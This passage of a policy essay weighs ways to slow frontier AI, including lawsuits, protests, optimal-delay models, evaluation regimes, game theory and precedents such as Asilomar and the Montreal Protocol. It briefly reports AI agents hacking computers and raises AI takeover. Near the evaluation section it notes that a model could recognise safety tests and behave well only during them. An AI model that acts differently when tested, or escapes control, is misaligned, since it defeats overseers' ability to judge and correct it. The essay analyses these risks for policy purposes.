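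No statute bans either of those, so the nonprofits have to argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, such as the computers that AI agents have hacked. The nonprofits also have to show that they lost money or property themselves. They say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat, and California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023.

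Private plaintiffs can't win damages under this law, so the companies' main worry is a court order. A judge seems unlikely to issue one, since it would mean freezing much of an industry to prevent a harm that hasn't happened yet. The suit could still matter if it survives the companies' first attempts to have it dismissed, because the nonprofits could then demand internal documents about the risks.

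### What followed pressure and what it caused

Restraint increased in the months after the employees' letter. On August 4, the White House reviewed a framework for vetting frontier models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. In a September 4 letter, the legislators behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to pace development together (New York State Assembly, 2026). Amodei called for a slowdown later that month, and six companies signed the White House accord on September 29.

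The employees were not responsible for all of this. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) shows that the White House was working on its framework before the letter appeared, and the letter described that work as "already underway". The government had already forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks and OpenAI to delay the full release of another. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic called for a coordinated pause mechanism on June 4. OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on July 21, a week before the letter.

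The attack is the most likely common cause. The state legislators cited models "going rogue", and Amodei gave the attack as one of two reasons for his September call. All of them might have acted even if no employee had signed the letter. The letter probably made it easier for executives to speak, since a chief executive who asks for a slowdown looks less eccentric when rivals' chief scientists have already asked for the means to achieve one. The AI Futures Project wrote its proposals for pacing American companies in about a week in direct response to the letter, which is a small effect but the easiest to trace.

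The hunger strikes show the same problem on a smaller scale. Four months after Trazzi fasted outside Hassabis's office, Hassabis told an interviewer in Davos that he thought he would advocate a pause if everyone else paused. This was close to what Trazzi had wanted to hear, but no evidence links the answer to his fast.

Researchers can sometimes isolate the effect of protest by studying protests whose size varied for an unrelated reason, such as the weather. Madestam and colleagues (2013) compared places where it rained during the Tea Party rallies of April 15, 2009, with places where it stayed dry. The dry places had larger rallies, later cast more Republican votes, and had representatives who voted more conservatively. So protest can change policy, at least when a political party is ready to take up the cause, but most Americans who worry about AI don't see a party ready to take up theirs.

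### How pressure can misfire

Pressure tends to fall on whoever is most likely to respond. Reichstadter fasted outside Anthropic, the company that talks most about safety, and nearly half the first day's signatures on the employees' letter came from its staff. If only Anthropic gives way, its less careful competitors gain ground. The nonprofits' suit avoids this problem by naming five companies. But its complaint quotes executives' own warnings, and Amodei has publicly put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at one in four. Using such statements against companies gives their leaders an incentive not to mention the danger.

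Social pressure can also succeed without restraining AI development. A developer can satisfy a town worried about water by installing a cooling system that reuses it, or one worried about electricity bills by paying for its own power plant, and still train the same models on the same chips. Unions may likewise accept retraining money or limits on layoffs. These are reasonable things to want, but campaigners who rely on such allies to restrain AI may lose them once companies meet their demands.

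The choice of argument affects whether the issue becomes partisan. Democrats and Republicans give similar weight to keeping AI under human control, but Labow found that they diverge more on environmental harm. A movement that grows mainly out of opposition to data centers could therefore lose Republicans who would have supported limits on superintelligence. Mowshowitz noted that some critics of the employees' letter already tried to equate it with joining the anti-data-center movement.

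Violence would probably do the most damage to a campaign for AI restraint. In November 2025, OpenAI told staff to stay inside its San Francisco offices after a reported threat from a man once associated with Stop AI, a protest group that says it is committed to nonviolence. In April 2026, an attacker threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. In a 2020 study of American protests in the 1960s, Omar Wasow found that peaceful civil rights protests moved nearby counties toward the Democrats, while violent ones shifted public concern to law and order and probably cost the Democrats the 1968 election. An attack on an AI company could similarly shift attention from what the company is building to how to protect its staff.

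## The costs of restraint and the conditions for lifting it

Slowing AI down also delays any good that a safe, more powerful AI would do, and some people will die waiting for it. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that superintelligence could save most of them by curing diseases and reversing aging.

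### When people alive today should want superintelligence

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with fatal heart disease who is considering surgery that may also kill him. He counts only the interests of people already alive and asks what would give them the longest lives.

In the simplest version, the choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If safe superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching therefore raises life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97% (1 − 40/1,400). If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33%.

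People can also wait while safety research lowers the risk. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best length of delay for different starting risks. The last column below, derived from the paper's formula, shows the risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile.

| Yearly fall in risk | Start at 20% | Start at 50% | Start at 80% | Start at 99% | Launch once risk reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
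| 1% | No delay | No delay | 14 years | 36 years | 69% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years | 1% |

The yearly falls in risk are proportional, so a 10% fall takes a risk of 50% to 45%. Let *m*₀ be the death rate before launch, *m*₁ the death rate after a safe launch, and *r* the continuous rate at which the risk falls. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the risk reaches (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). This threshold doesn't depend on the starting risk, which affects only how long it takes to reach it. When the risk halves every year, starting at 99% instead of 20% adds little more than two years to the best delay. But if the risk falls by only 1% a year, even people facing a 50% chance of death should launch at once, because waiting barely lowers the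 risk and one in 40 of them dies each year.

Other assumptions change the length of the wait less, as long as safety research is reasonably productive. For a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's variants give waits of 6.7 to 11.3 years, depending on how much people discount the future, how much better life becomes and how averse they are to gambling with their lives. But if the risk falls by only 1% a year, discounting the future at 3% a year changes the result from no delay to a 29-year wait.

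Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers first have a system capable enough to be dangerous, because they can then test that system and use it to help with the research. He therefore advises developing the system quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it fully ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). This plan works only if someone is still able to pause at that point. *The Closing Window* (2026), from MIRI, examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI by the time they want to.

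*Optimal timing for superintelligence* has angered some people who worry about AI risk. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström called its position accelerationist and abhorrent. A commenter on the LessWrong version expected people to quote the surgery comparison as a vague argument for going faster, although the calculation leaves out most of the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he doesn't consider the narrow moral view behind the calculation the whole truth, but thinks it is worth working out as part of a fuller view.

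### The test for one more year

Carlsmith accepts the basic trade-off but thinks that leaving out future people is a "morally glaring omission". He also thinks Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year is too high. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%, and Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day implies nearly the same rate. The 2.5% comes from treating 40 remaining years of life as a constant one-in-40 risk of dying each year. But most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now, so the lower rate fits better for a delay of a few years.

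Carlsmith's test weighs the risks of waiting one more year against the benefits. For people alive today, the risk is a 0.75% chance of dying before safe superintelligence arrives. For civilization, he uses a 0.1% yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from something other than AI, such as an engineered pandemic or nuclear war. If safe superintelligence would remove both dangers, another year is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from AI by more than roughly those amounts.

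Suppose the risk from AI is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. The first year of delay lowers it by 2 percentage points, so waiting easily passes both tests. After about nine years the risk has fallen to 7.5%, and another year would lower it by only 0.75 points. At that point, people who care only about those now alive should go ahead, while people who care mainly about whether humanity has a future should wait until the risk reaches 1%, which takes about 28 years. With the same starting risk and rate of progress, Bostrom's figures gave a wait of eight months.

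These results depend heavily on the 0.1% background risk. If weaker AI helped terrorists make biological weapons and the background risk rose to 1% a year, the 28 years would shrink to less than seven. If superintelligence removed only half of the background risk, waiting would remain worthwhile for longer. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed the same two kinds of risk and was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to take a gamble of a few percent. Binder also found that selfish actors should accept more risk, as the gap between nine and 28 years suggests.

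Carlsmith concludes that if everyone could stop and restart sensibly, at least a few years of delay, and perhaps many more, would probably be worthwhile. But he warns advocates of restraint against treating any risk, even 1%, as a sufficient reason to wait. If a 1% risk falls by a twentieth each year, another year of delay lowers it by 0.05 percentage points, which is less than the background risk to civilization.

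Waiting also harms some people more than others. Bostrom points out that people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should generally want superintelligence sooner than people who are young and comfortable.

### Who holds the power to stop

Besides causing delay, actual restraint needs someone to enforce it, and Carlsmith's greatest worry about its side effects is that this could concentrate power. A national regulator can approve AI models without owning any, but no neutral body can do this between countries. Because rivals won't show one another their secrets, an international regime tends toward either one shared project or one state strong enough to impose its rules on everyone else. Either would control the most powerful AI and have the authority to stop competitors. Other countries might attack a state before it gained that much power, which is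 the danger Patell and Guest want to reduce.

Bostrom fears that a pause that exempts national security would move AI work from companies to the military, where the public would see less of it and where it could help someone stage a coup.

Racing can concentrate power too, since the winner may become far stronger than everyone else. A slower pace would give legislatures and courts time to prepare. Carlsmith also suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, making their powers expire on a set date and requiring them to work openly. These protections work only while the people in charge obey them. Researchers seldom lose technical knowledge during a pause, but the political situation can easily get worse.

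*It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes a conflict between restricting access to powerful models to prevent misuse and distributing them widely to prevent concentration of power. Neither extreme is likely to end well. This favors rules that slow every company without giving anyone else control of its AI. A cap on research compute does that, whereas a merged international project would take control away from the companies.

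### Losing ground to authoritarian states

Democracies might restrain themselves while authoritarian governments keep developing AI. Amodei rejects a pause partly for this reason. Carlsmith thinks people concerned about AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this trade-off. They may believe that permanent dictatorship would be much less bad than extinction, or that nobody could control superintelligence anyway, but he doubts that either belief justifies ignoring the danger.

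The AI Futures Project replies that slowing American companies would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and worse methods to steal. How far this helps depends on the size of the American lead and how long each country is delayed. Suppose the United States leads by nine months and a new law delays its companies by a year. If China were unaffected, it would finish three months ahead. If the weaker American models delayed China by four months, the United States would keep a one-month lead. The four-month figure is a guess, and the effect would shrink as China relied less on American work.

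Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China's government seemed determined to race regardless, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing. But talks use up the American lead, and a government that wants to catch up has a reason to prolong them.

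### Progress stored up during a pause

A pause on training doesn't necessarily stop people from making more chips or finding better methods. If that progress continues, it creates an overhang that developers could use all at once when the pause ends. If the world's stock of AI compute kept doubling every seven months for two years, it would grow to about 11 times its original size. If the compute needed for a given result also halved every eight months, developers could do eight times as much with each unit. The combined effect would be equivalent to having about 86 times the original compute.

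Without the pause, developers would have had the same 86-fold increase spread over two years. The overhang therefore squeezes progress into a shorter period without adding to it. Bostrom worries that people would then have had no chance to get used to weaker systems and learn from their failures. In the worst case, the pause would last until dangerous AI could run on ordinary home computers and no government could control it any longer.

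Both growth rates would probably fall during a pause. Companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't train on them, and researchers would have less compute for experiments. A government could also lift the limit in stages. Tripling the limit four times, with a safety check before each increase, would cover nearly all of the 86-fold jump. This works only if the government still controls the chips when it starts lifting the limit, so a pause that collapses is much more dangerous than one that ends on purpose.

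### Backlash

If a pause comes too early and seems pointless, people may reject another when they need it. Bostrom lists this among many ways a pause could go wrong. Warnings that don't come true could discredit the people who gave them. Companies might respond to a campaign by playing down the danger and cutting their safety researchers' influence. Badly written rules could slow useful products and create a lot of paperwork without making dangerous products safer.

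The worry that calls for restraint discredit the idea when no catastrophe follows has been partly tested only once. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Developers ignored it and no catastrophe followed, but three years later the heads of several leading companies were asking for slower progress themselves. However, a pause in which people had lost their jobs or savings might have caused more resentment than the letter did.

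Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks many people in AI safety worry far too much about overregulation, since regulating too little would do much more harm. She thinks badly designed rules would often just slow AI down by accident, which she also considers a comparatively small harm. Her argument is strong against fears of wasted paperwork but weaker against Bostrom's worry about discredited warnings, since a bad rule now could also make people reject a necessary one later.

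### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would avoid most of these costs by not restricting the technology. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because businesses and institutions adopt new inventions slowly. They think this gives society time to adjust, and that people can control AI mainly through how they use it.

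Narayanan and Kapoor argue that keeping powerful AI in a few hands would be hard to enforce, because building it keeps getting cheaper, and would make society more fragile. If only a few companies may build the most capable models, a single flaw or theft can affect everyone. They prefer resilience, which means making society better at preventing, absorbing and recovering from harm wherever it comes from. Examples include securing software, requiring companies to report incidents, and giving defenders access to good AI. These measures help whether or not AI turns out to be unusually dangerous, and they don't require anyone to decide in advance which models to forbid.

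Resilience suits harms that people survive and can learn from, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet, which would leave little time to learn from smaller failures. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks also offers little protection if the danger starts inside an AI company, where staff adopt each new model almost immediately. Still, many resilience measures would be worth taking even with a pause, and someone who thinks the risk of losing control of AI is near zero has little reason to want anything beyond those measures.

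### What the time is for

Slowing down doesn't make anyone more careful by itself. *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* complains that advocates of a slowdown never explain how it would lead to better decisions, except for those who want to wait for enhanced human intelligence. There are at least four answers, and each needs a different kind of pause. The lengths below are rough guesses, based partly on Carlsmith's discussion:

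| Use of the time | Length of pause | What the rules must allow |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research by people | Many years if the problem is hard | Experiments on existing models |
| Alignment research by AI | One year to several | Strong models and a lot of compute to run them |
| Human enhancement | More than a decade | Biological research, but little or no frontier AI |
| Preparing institutions | No clear end point | Ordinary use of existing AI |

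Carlsmith favors having AI do the alignment research, because human researchers are scarce and slow. But the models most useful for this work are also the most likely to be dangerous, and the compute that runs them could equally speed up capability research. A ban on running strong models would reduce these risks, but it would also remove the main reason to expect quick results.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI recommend enhancing human intelligence until people are smart enough to solve alignment, which they don't think today's researchers can do. Carlsmith objects that scientists would first have to develop the methods, then wait for the enhanced people to exist and do the research. Enhanced people could also seek power, for some of the same reasons that AI might. A quicker version would be to copy whole human brains into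 computers, where they could think faster and in large numbers. Carlsmith cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people now work directly on this, and he thinks the technology is still far off. AI could speed up the work, but the rules restraining AI would then have to permit a lot of it.

Preparing institutions might mean passing new laws on who may use powerful AI, planning for mass unemployment, or finding better ways for governments to work together. Governments could also use the time to build a stronger system of restraint. Larsen and Dean say their compute cap might gain a year, which would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so governments should use that year to set up something more durable.

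Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland doubts that this would be enough to make superintelligence safe with high confidence. Much of their disagreement is about how fast research lowers the risk. If the risk starts at 25% and halves each year, two years bring it down to about 6%. If it falls by only 10% a year, two years leave it at 20%. The 60-day waiting period that Gould and Bostock modeled would gain only about four months, which would leave the risk at 20% even at the faster rate.

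### Deciding when to go on

Any temporary restraint needs a way to approve the next step, which Carlsmith calls green-lighting. A developer has too much to gain from approval to judge its own case. Within one country, an independent regulator can decide after reading the developer's safety case, but secrecy makes this much harder between rival countries.

The evidence would come from tests, studies of how a model works, records of its behavior in use, and proof that the company can contain the model. But Westover thinks nobody yet knows how to show that a dangerously capable model is safe, so a regulator may have little evidence to rely on.

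One option is to require near certainty before lifting restraint, such as a formal proof of safety or an overwhelming scientific consensus, but in practice this could mean never lifting it. Carlsmith thinks that never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake, and he doesn't expect restraint to hold well enough for anyone to have that choice. Anyone setting a standard also has to consider projects outside the agreement. Suppose an approved project carries a 10% risk and a secret one, six months behind, carries 50%. If the approved project is held back until its risk falls to 1%, the secret one could launch first.

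A pause might become permanent without anyone choosing that. Bostrom describes a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps deciding to wait another minute. The people in charge of a pause could keep postponing the launch in the same way, especially if most of them were young and healthy. Grace considers this unlikely because people won't forget about superintelligence if it would be so valuable. The risk depends on who enforces the pause, since a single world authority could keep postponing more easily than several competing governments could.

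A fixed date has the opposite fault, because it ignores what researchers learn during the pause. In one of Bostrom's models, the chance that a system fails each safety test equals the chance that it would cause a catastrophe. Suppose a new system is equally likely to carry a 5% risk or an 80% risk, so the average risk is 42.5%. The average falls to about 18% if the system passes one test and to about 8% if it passes a second. If it fails the first test, the average rises to about 76%. A law that ended the pause on a set day would allow a launch in all these cases. Bostrom therefore recommends a policy that responds to test results, even if nobody can say in advance when it will allow a launch.

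That calculation assumes the tests are independent and the system doesn't know it is being tested. A system that recognized the tests and behaved well only during them would pass every time, and the estimated risk would keep falling while the real risk stayed the same. Evaluators therefore need evidence that a model can't easily fake, as well as the authority to say no even after a long run of passes.

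Leicht calls it a blunder to halt AI and then resume in a worse position. Carlsmith would avoid a single large restart by applying standards at every new level of capability. Each approval would cover one limited step, and evaluators could use what they learned from that step to judge the next. Developers would also have less stored-up progress to release at once.

As with a monthly risk ceiling, though, a regulator needs to limit total risk as well as the risk of each step, because six steps that each carry a 2% chance of catastrophe carry a combined chance of about 11%. Companies would also get six chances to pressure the regulator. Carlsmith concedes that a complete halt may be the only rule simple enough to agree on at first, and that it could still be worthwhile if the next step were dangerous enough. Governments would then have to work out how to approve further steps while the halt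 was in force and some participants were losing patience.

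## How the five forms work together

Embedded evaluators show how one form of restraint can build on another. Anthropic accepted them without waiting for other companies, which is starting to show whether a frontier company can give outsiders that much access and keep working. The White House accord then got five more companies to accept outside audits in principle. But a company that dislikes being watched can hire a lenient auditor, and only a law like the SAFE AI Act could put a government evaluator in its offices. Even a law does little about undeclared projects. Chip limits help because a secret project that is short of chips takes longer and has to find a source of hardware. Congress is also more likely to pass such a law if voters and the companies' own staff ask for it.

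The forms also depend on one another in other ways. Legislators who have never seen an evaluator at work will probably write bad rules for evaluators, and Nvidia can ignore a chip limit that isn't backed by law.

### Penalties, checks and trust

The two-player game gives a rough idea of how much the forms add to one another. In the original version, each side got 0.54 if both slowed, 0.29 if both rushed, 0.50 if it rushed while the other slowed, and 0.08 if it slowed while the other rushed. Slowing made sense for a side only if it was at least 84% sure the other would slow too.

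Suppose that a fine, a trade sanction or some other unavoidable penalty lowers the payoff from rushing by *t*. Slowing then leaves a player 0.04 + *t* better off than rushing if the rival slows, and 0.21 − *t* worse off if the rival rushes. Slowing is the better bet when *p*, the probability that the rival will slow, is above (0.21 − *t*)/0.25.

Each 0.01 of penalty therefore lowers the confidence a player needs in its rival before slowing by four percentage points. A penalty of 0.05 lowers it from 84% to 64%, so the two governments that rushed when they were 80% sure of each other would both slow. Trust stops mattering only when the penalty is above 0.21, because slowing is then better even against a rival that is certain to rush. A penalty that large is severe, since it is more than two-fifths of what a player gets by rushing alone.

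Verification reduces the same loss. Let *d* again be the chance of catching a cheat in time, and suppose that only the side that cheated first pays the penalty. A player that slows while its rival rushes then loses 0.21 × (1 − *d*) − *t*. The table shows how sure each side has to be of the other:

| Penalty for rushing | No checks | 50% chance of catching a cheat | 75% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
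| None | 84% | 72% | 57% | 34% |
| 0.05 | 64% | 38% | 3% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 44% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 24% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A penalty of 0.05 with a 50% chance of catching a cheat lowers the threshold to 38%. Reaching the same threshold would take a penalty of about 0.115 with no inspections, or an 88% chance of catching a cheat with no penalty. Modest enforcement and decent inspection together can therefore achieve what either alone could achieve only if it were much stronger. If anything, the table overstates the trust needed, because it leaves out that a cheat who is caught early also loses most of the prize.

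Chip limits can raise the odds of detection. Suppose inspectors have a 20% chance each month of finding a secret training run that takes three months. They then have a 49% chance of finding it before it finishes. If the cheat can get only half as many chips, the run takes six months and the chance rises to 74%. With a penalty of 0.05, the confidence needed falls from 39% to 5%. This assumes that a run on fewer chips is just as easy to find each month, which may be too optimistic.

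A rival that thinks AI is safe is much harder to restrain. It gains 0.40 by rushing, whatever the other side does, so only a penalty above 0.40 will stop it. Convincing it of the danger would take far less effort, if the evidence is good enough.

All these figures depend on the original game's invented values, so the pattern matters more than the exact thresholds. The game also doesn't specify who imposes the penalty. A national government can fine its own companies, but nobody can fine the United States or China. Between countries, the penalty has to be something the other side controls, such as access to chips or markets.

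### Asilomar

People have restrained other technologies with mixtures of these forms. In 1971, the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumors in hamsters into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist telephoned to object, and Berg eventually shelved the experiment. Three years later, a committee that Berg chaired asked scientists to hold off on several types of experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) found that everyone complied, although some disagreed with the moratorium and nobody enforced it.

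About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to decide how to resume recombinant DNA research. On the last evening, a law professor explained how people might sue them if the research hurt anyone, which scared many of them. The next day they agreed on rules that matched the precautions to the risk of each experiment and banned a few experiments completely. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, reports that a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) adopted the conference's provisional statement the day after the conference, as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The NIH paid for most of the research, so nearly all academic biologists had to follow its rules. Companies followed them voluntarily. The restrictions were not substantially relaxed until the end of 1978.

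Caution started this process, and social pressure within a small field was enough to maintain it for the seven months of the moratorium. After that, restraint depended mostly on the NIH's control of research funding, while the threat of lawsuits and legislation kept people cooperative.

Frontier AI companies have no equivalent of the NIH, since most of their money comes from investors and customers. They also have more to lose by waiting than the biologists did. A biologist who waited seven months didn't fall behind as long as the others waited too, and could be fairly confident that they would. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace cites, suspects that even biologists would find such a consensus harder to reach today, because competition and commercial pressure have grown.

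Asilomar is also weaker evidence that rivals will restrain themselves than it looks. The organizers kept military uses off the agenda, and the Soviet Union was setting up Biopreparat, its bioweapons program, at about the same time, so the universal compliance was among scientists who worked in the open. Berg and others noticed that even these scientists tended to think their own experiments were safe while agreeing that other people's might not be. If AI developers do the same, caution will require outside evaluators even at well-meaning companies.

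### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives a germ new or stronger abilities, often to learn what might evolve in nature. In January 2012, after an outcry over experiments that made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets, 39 researchers agreed to stop that kind of work for 60 days. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, the researchers extended the pause by almost eight months and declared it over after a year.

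The U.S. government intervened in October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories. It stopped new funding for work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals, and initially identified 18 projects that the pause might affect (U.S. government, 2014). It stopped the work it paid for under contract, asked scientists with grants to pause voluntarily, and allowed exceptions for urgent public health or national security needs. It planned to take 12 months to settle on a permanent policy.

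The US pause on funding gain-of-function research lasted 38 months. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* ended it in December 2017, when officials began judging each proposal against eight criteria. One criterion required researchers to show that no safer experiment could answer their question equally well. In CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch points out a weakness in it. If the question is whether one specific strain can easily evolve to spread between ferrets, only the dangerous experiment will answer it, so the proposal always meets that criterion. AI companies could likewise meet a safety standard by framing the question narrowly, if the standard let them choose the framing.

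Funding rules were again the main restraint, and they again didn't cover all the research. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 2026) bans federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research and can make violators ineligible for federal life sciences funds for up to five years. But according to its first footnote, stopping all such research at American institutions would take further legislation. Carlsmith cites gain-of-function research as work that governments already make illegal, to support the idea that a committed government could also deter banned AI research. This overstates the precedent for the United States, where federal policy still relies mostly on laboratories wanting federal money, twelve years after the first funding pause.

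Most frontier AI development would fall into that gap. The government is a large customer of some AI companies and could refuse to buy from reckless ones, but those companies could sell to other customers. An AI rule therefore has to bind private companies from the start, which is why statutes matter more for AI than they did for biology.

### Encryption

The American attempt to control encryption shows what can happen when a government relies almost entirely on enforcement. The United States had long treated strong encryption as a munition that companies needed a license to export. In 1993, the Clinton administration also proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls but let the authorities obtain the keys. Under this general approach, called key escrow, a trusted third party would hold a key to everyone's encrypted messages.

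New America, a think tank, says the evidence against key escrow was overwhelming by 1997. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* argues that key escrow finally failed because industry warned it would hold back the growth of American technology companies around the world. Export controls lasted a little longer. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, companies and privacy groups lobbied Congress, the administration announced in September 1999 that it would relax the controls, and new rules followed in January 2000.

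The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* explains that judges ruled both ways on whether computer code is protected speech, depending largely on whether they saw the software as a form of expression or as a working device. The rulings were therefore more mixed than people sometimes suggest when they credit the courts with ending the controls.

The controls had some effect. For years, American companies sold weaker encryption abroad than at home, and *It Came From Planet Clipper* suggests that the long-term policy behind the failed chip achieved at least one of its aims. But the other forms were missing or worked against the government. Social pressure favored encryption, foreign companies could sell stronger products, and anyone could copy the methods. Phil Zimmermann, who wrote a popular encryption program, exported its source code by printing it as a book.

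A ban on publishing AI training methods could easily fail the same way. Chips are a better target because, unlike methods, they can't be distributed in a book. Most of the public is also worried about the technology itself this time. But AI companies can still make the argument that defeated key escrow, and they are much bigger than the software companies of the 1990s.

### The ozone layer

In 1974, chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, might destroy the ozone layer. Many Americans stopped buying the sprays, and one large manufacturer, S. C. Johnson, gave up CFC propellants in 1975. The United States banned CFC propellants in non-essential aerosols in 1978. In 1987, countries adopted the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out CFCs worldwide, and it took effect in 1989.

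All five forms were present in some version: a cautious company, worried customers, a national ban, an agreement, and a shrinking supply of the chemicals. The treaty's trade rules probably did the most to keep it together. Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* explains that the ban on trade between members and non-members removed the competitive advantage of staying out, while some members received financial aid. In the game, a trade ban penalizes rushing, and aid raises the value of slowing together.

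In Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, the economist Scott Barrett contrasts the Montreal Protocol with the Paris climate accord. He says that countries want "some kind of assurance that others will contribute", and that Paris fails to give it to them. The lack of such assurance is also the problem in a stag hunt.

AI is harder to restrain than CFCs were, for three reasons. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, but an AI company that gives up a more powerful model has no substitute that would keep it level with its rivals. Scientists can also detect CFCs in the air. In 2018 they found that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. New training methods can't be detected this way. Finally, nine years passed between the American aerosol ban and the signing of the Montreal Protocol,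 and most people expect AI policy to have less time than that.

An AI treaty could copy the trade ban by denying advanced chips to countries that stay out. This would hurt most countries badly, but it would hurt China less each year as its own chip industry grows.

### Where the forms conflict

Combining several forms can also weaken some of them. Export controls on chips, for example, may lengthen the American lead but reduce China's trust in the United States. By the arithmetic above, offsetting each ten-point loss of trust would require raising the penalty by 0.025.

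It is hard to tell how much the controls have soured relations. China's government objects to them, but it still agreed to a dialogue on AI in September 2026 while they were in force. Some people expect the controls to help. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Carlsmith quotes, thinks the time to offer China a deal is when the United States is clearly going to win, because China will then have no better option. This might work, but China might also resort to sabotage if it expects to lose, and by then the American government might have lost interest in a deal.

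Voluntary pledges can take the place of laws. Many scientists went to Asilomar partly to avoid outside regulation, and they largely succeeded. Grace writes that no other federal regulations on the problem followed, although some members of Congress wanted them and the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed a temporary ban. Berg thinks Congress lost interest once it saw that the technology could make money. This turned out well because recombinant DNA was much safer than people had feared. If it had been dangerous, companies' compliance with the rules would still have been voluntary.

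But pledges can also become rules very quickly. The NIH adopted the Asilomar statement within a day because it had power over the field and was ready to act. No such body is ready to do the same for the White House accord yet. Congress could address this by setting a date after which the accord's commitments become compulsory unless it has passed something better.

Social pressure and law can both discourage caution. If campaigners slow only the most careful company, its practices become associated with falling behind, and rivals are less likely to copy them. California's law gives companies a reason to promise less. The NIH avoided both problems by applying the same rules to everyone who wanted its funding.

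Domestic limits may help foreign rivals, but they also leave those rivals with less to copy. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. If both estimates are right, Chinese developers would advance at one-third to two-thirds of their present speed without new American work to copy.

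The group also argues that American companies can't yet keep a determined government out of their systems, so if they race to superhuman AI now, China might steal it almost immediately. If they slowed down and used the time to improve their security, they might have a larger lead when it mattered. This is plausible, but it depends on the companies doing the security work, and a company told to slow down could just as easily spend the time on better products.

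### What to start first

In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the United States and China reach a deal before either seriously regulates its own companies. In August 2026, the project suggested that it may be better to start with domestic regulation and expand to other countries later.

Starting at home requires only one government's consent. It would give auditors practice before they had to satisfy a suspicious foreign power, and China might adopt similar rules for its own safety. The main drawback is that a domestic slowdown gains a year or so at most, whereas the group thinks an international agreement could gain years and possibly decades.

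If two countries start with an international deal, neither has to hold back before the other does. But each may insist that the other go first. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States offered to give up its nuclear weapons once a system of international control was working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

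Slowing domestic companies before starting international talks is risky because the talks could take years. The Montreal Protocol took effect nearly four years after the first ozone convention opened for signature in 1985. If the United States slowed its companies and only then began talks that took as long, the year it had available would run out almost three years before the talks produced a working agreement. This favors starting a moderate domestic limit and international talks at the same time, and saving a stricter domestic slowdown for when it would do the most good.

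The AI Futures Project suggests making the American limit on risk depend on what China does, which would give China a reason to slow down. But it would also give American companies a reason to exaggerate Chinese progress, so the limit should be set by someone who doesn't benefit from loosening it.

Past cases suggest that, within a country, it is better to try a practice and build support for it before making it compulsory. Encryption controls had little public support and collapsed when industry turned against them. The American CFC ban came after customers and at least one manufacturer had begun to change. But there may not be time to follow this order with AI. The AI Futures Project wants the government and companies to test all of its proposals now, starting with a requirement to spend 5–20% of compute on safety research, so that working versions are ready at short notice.

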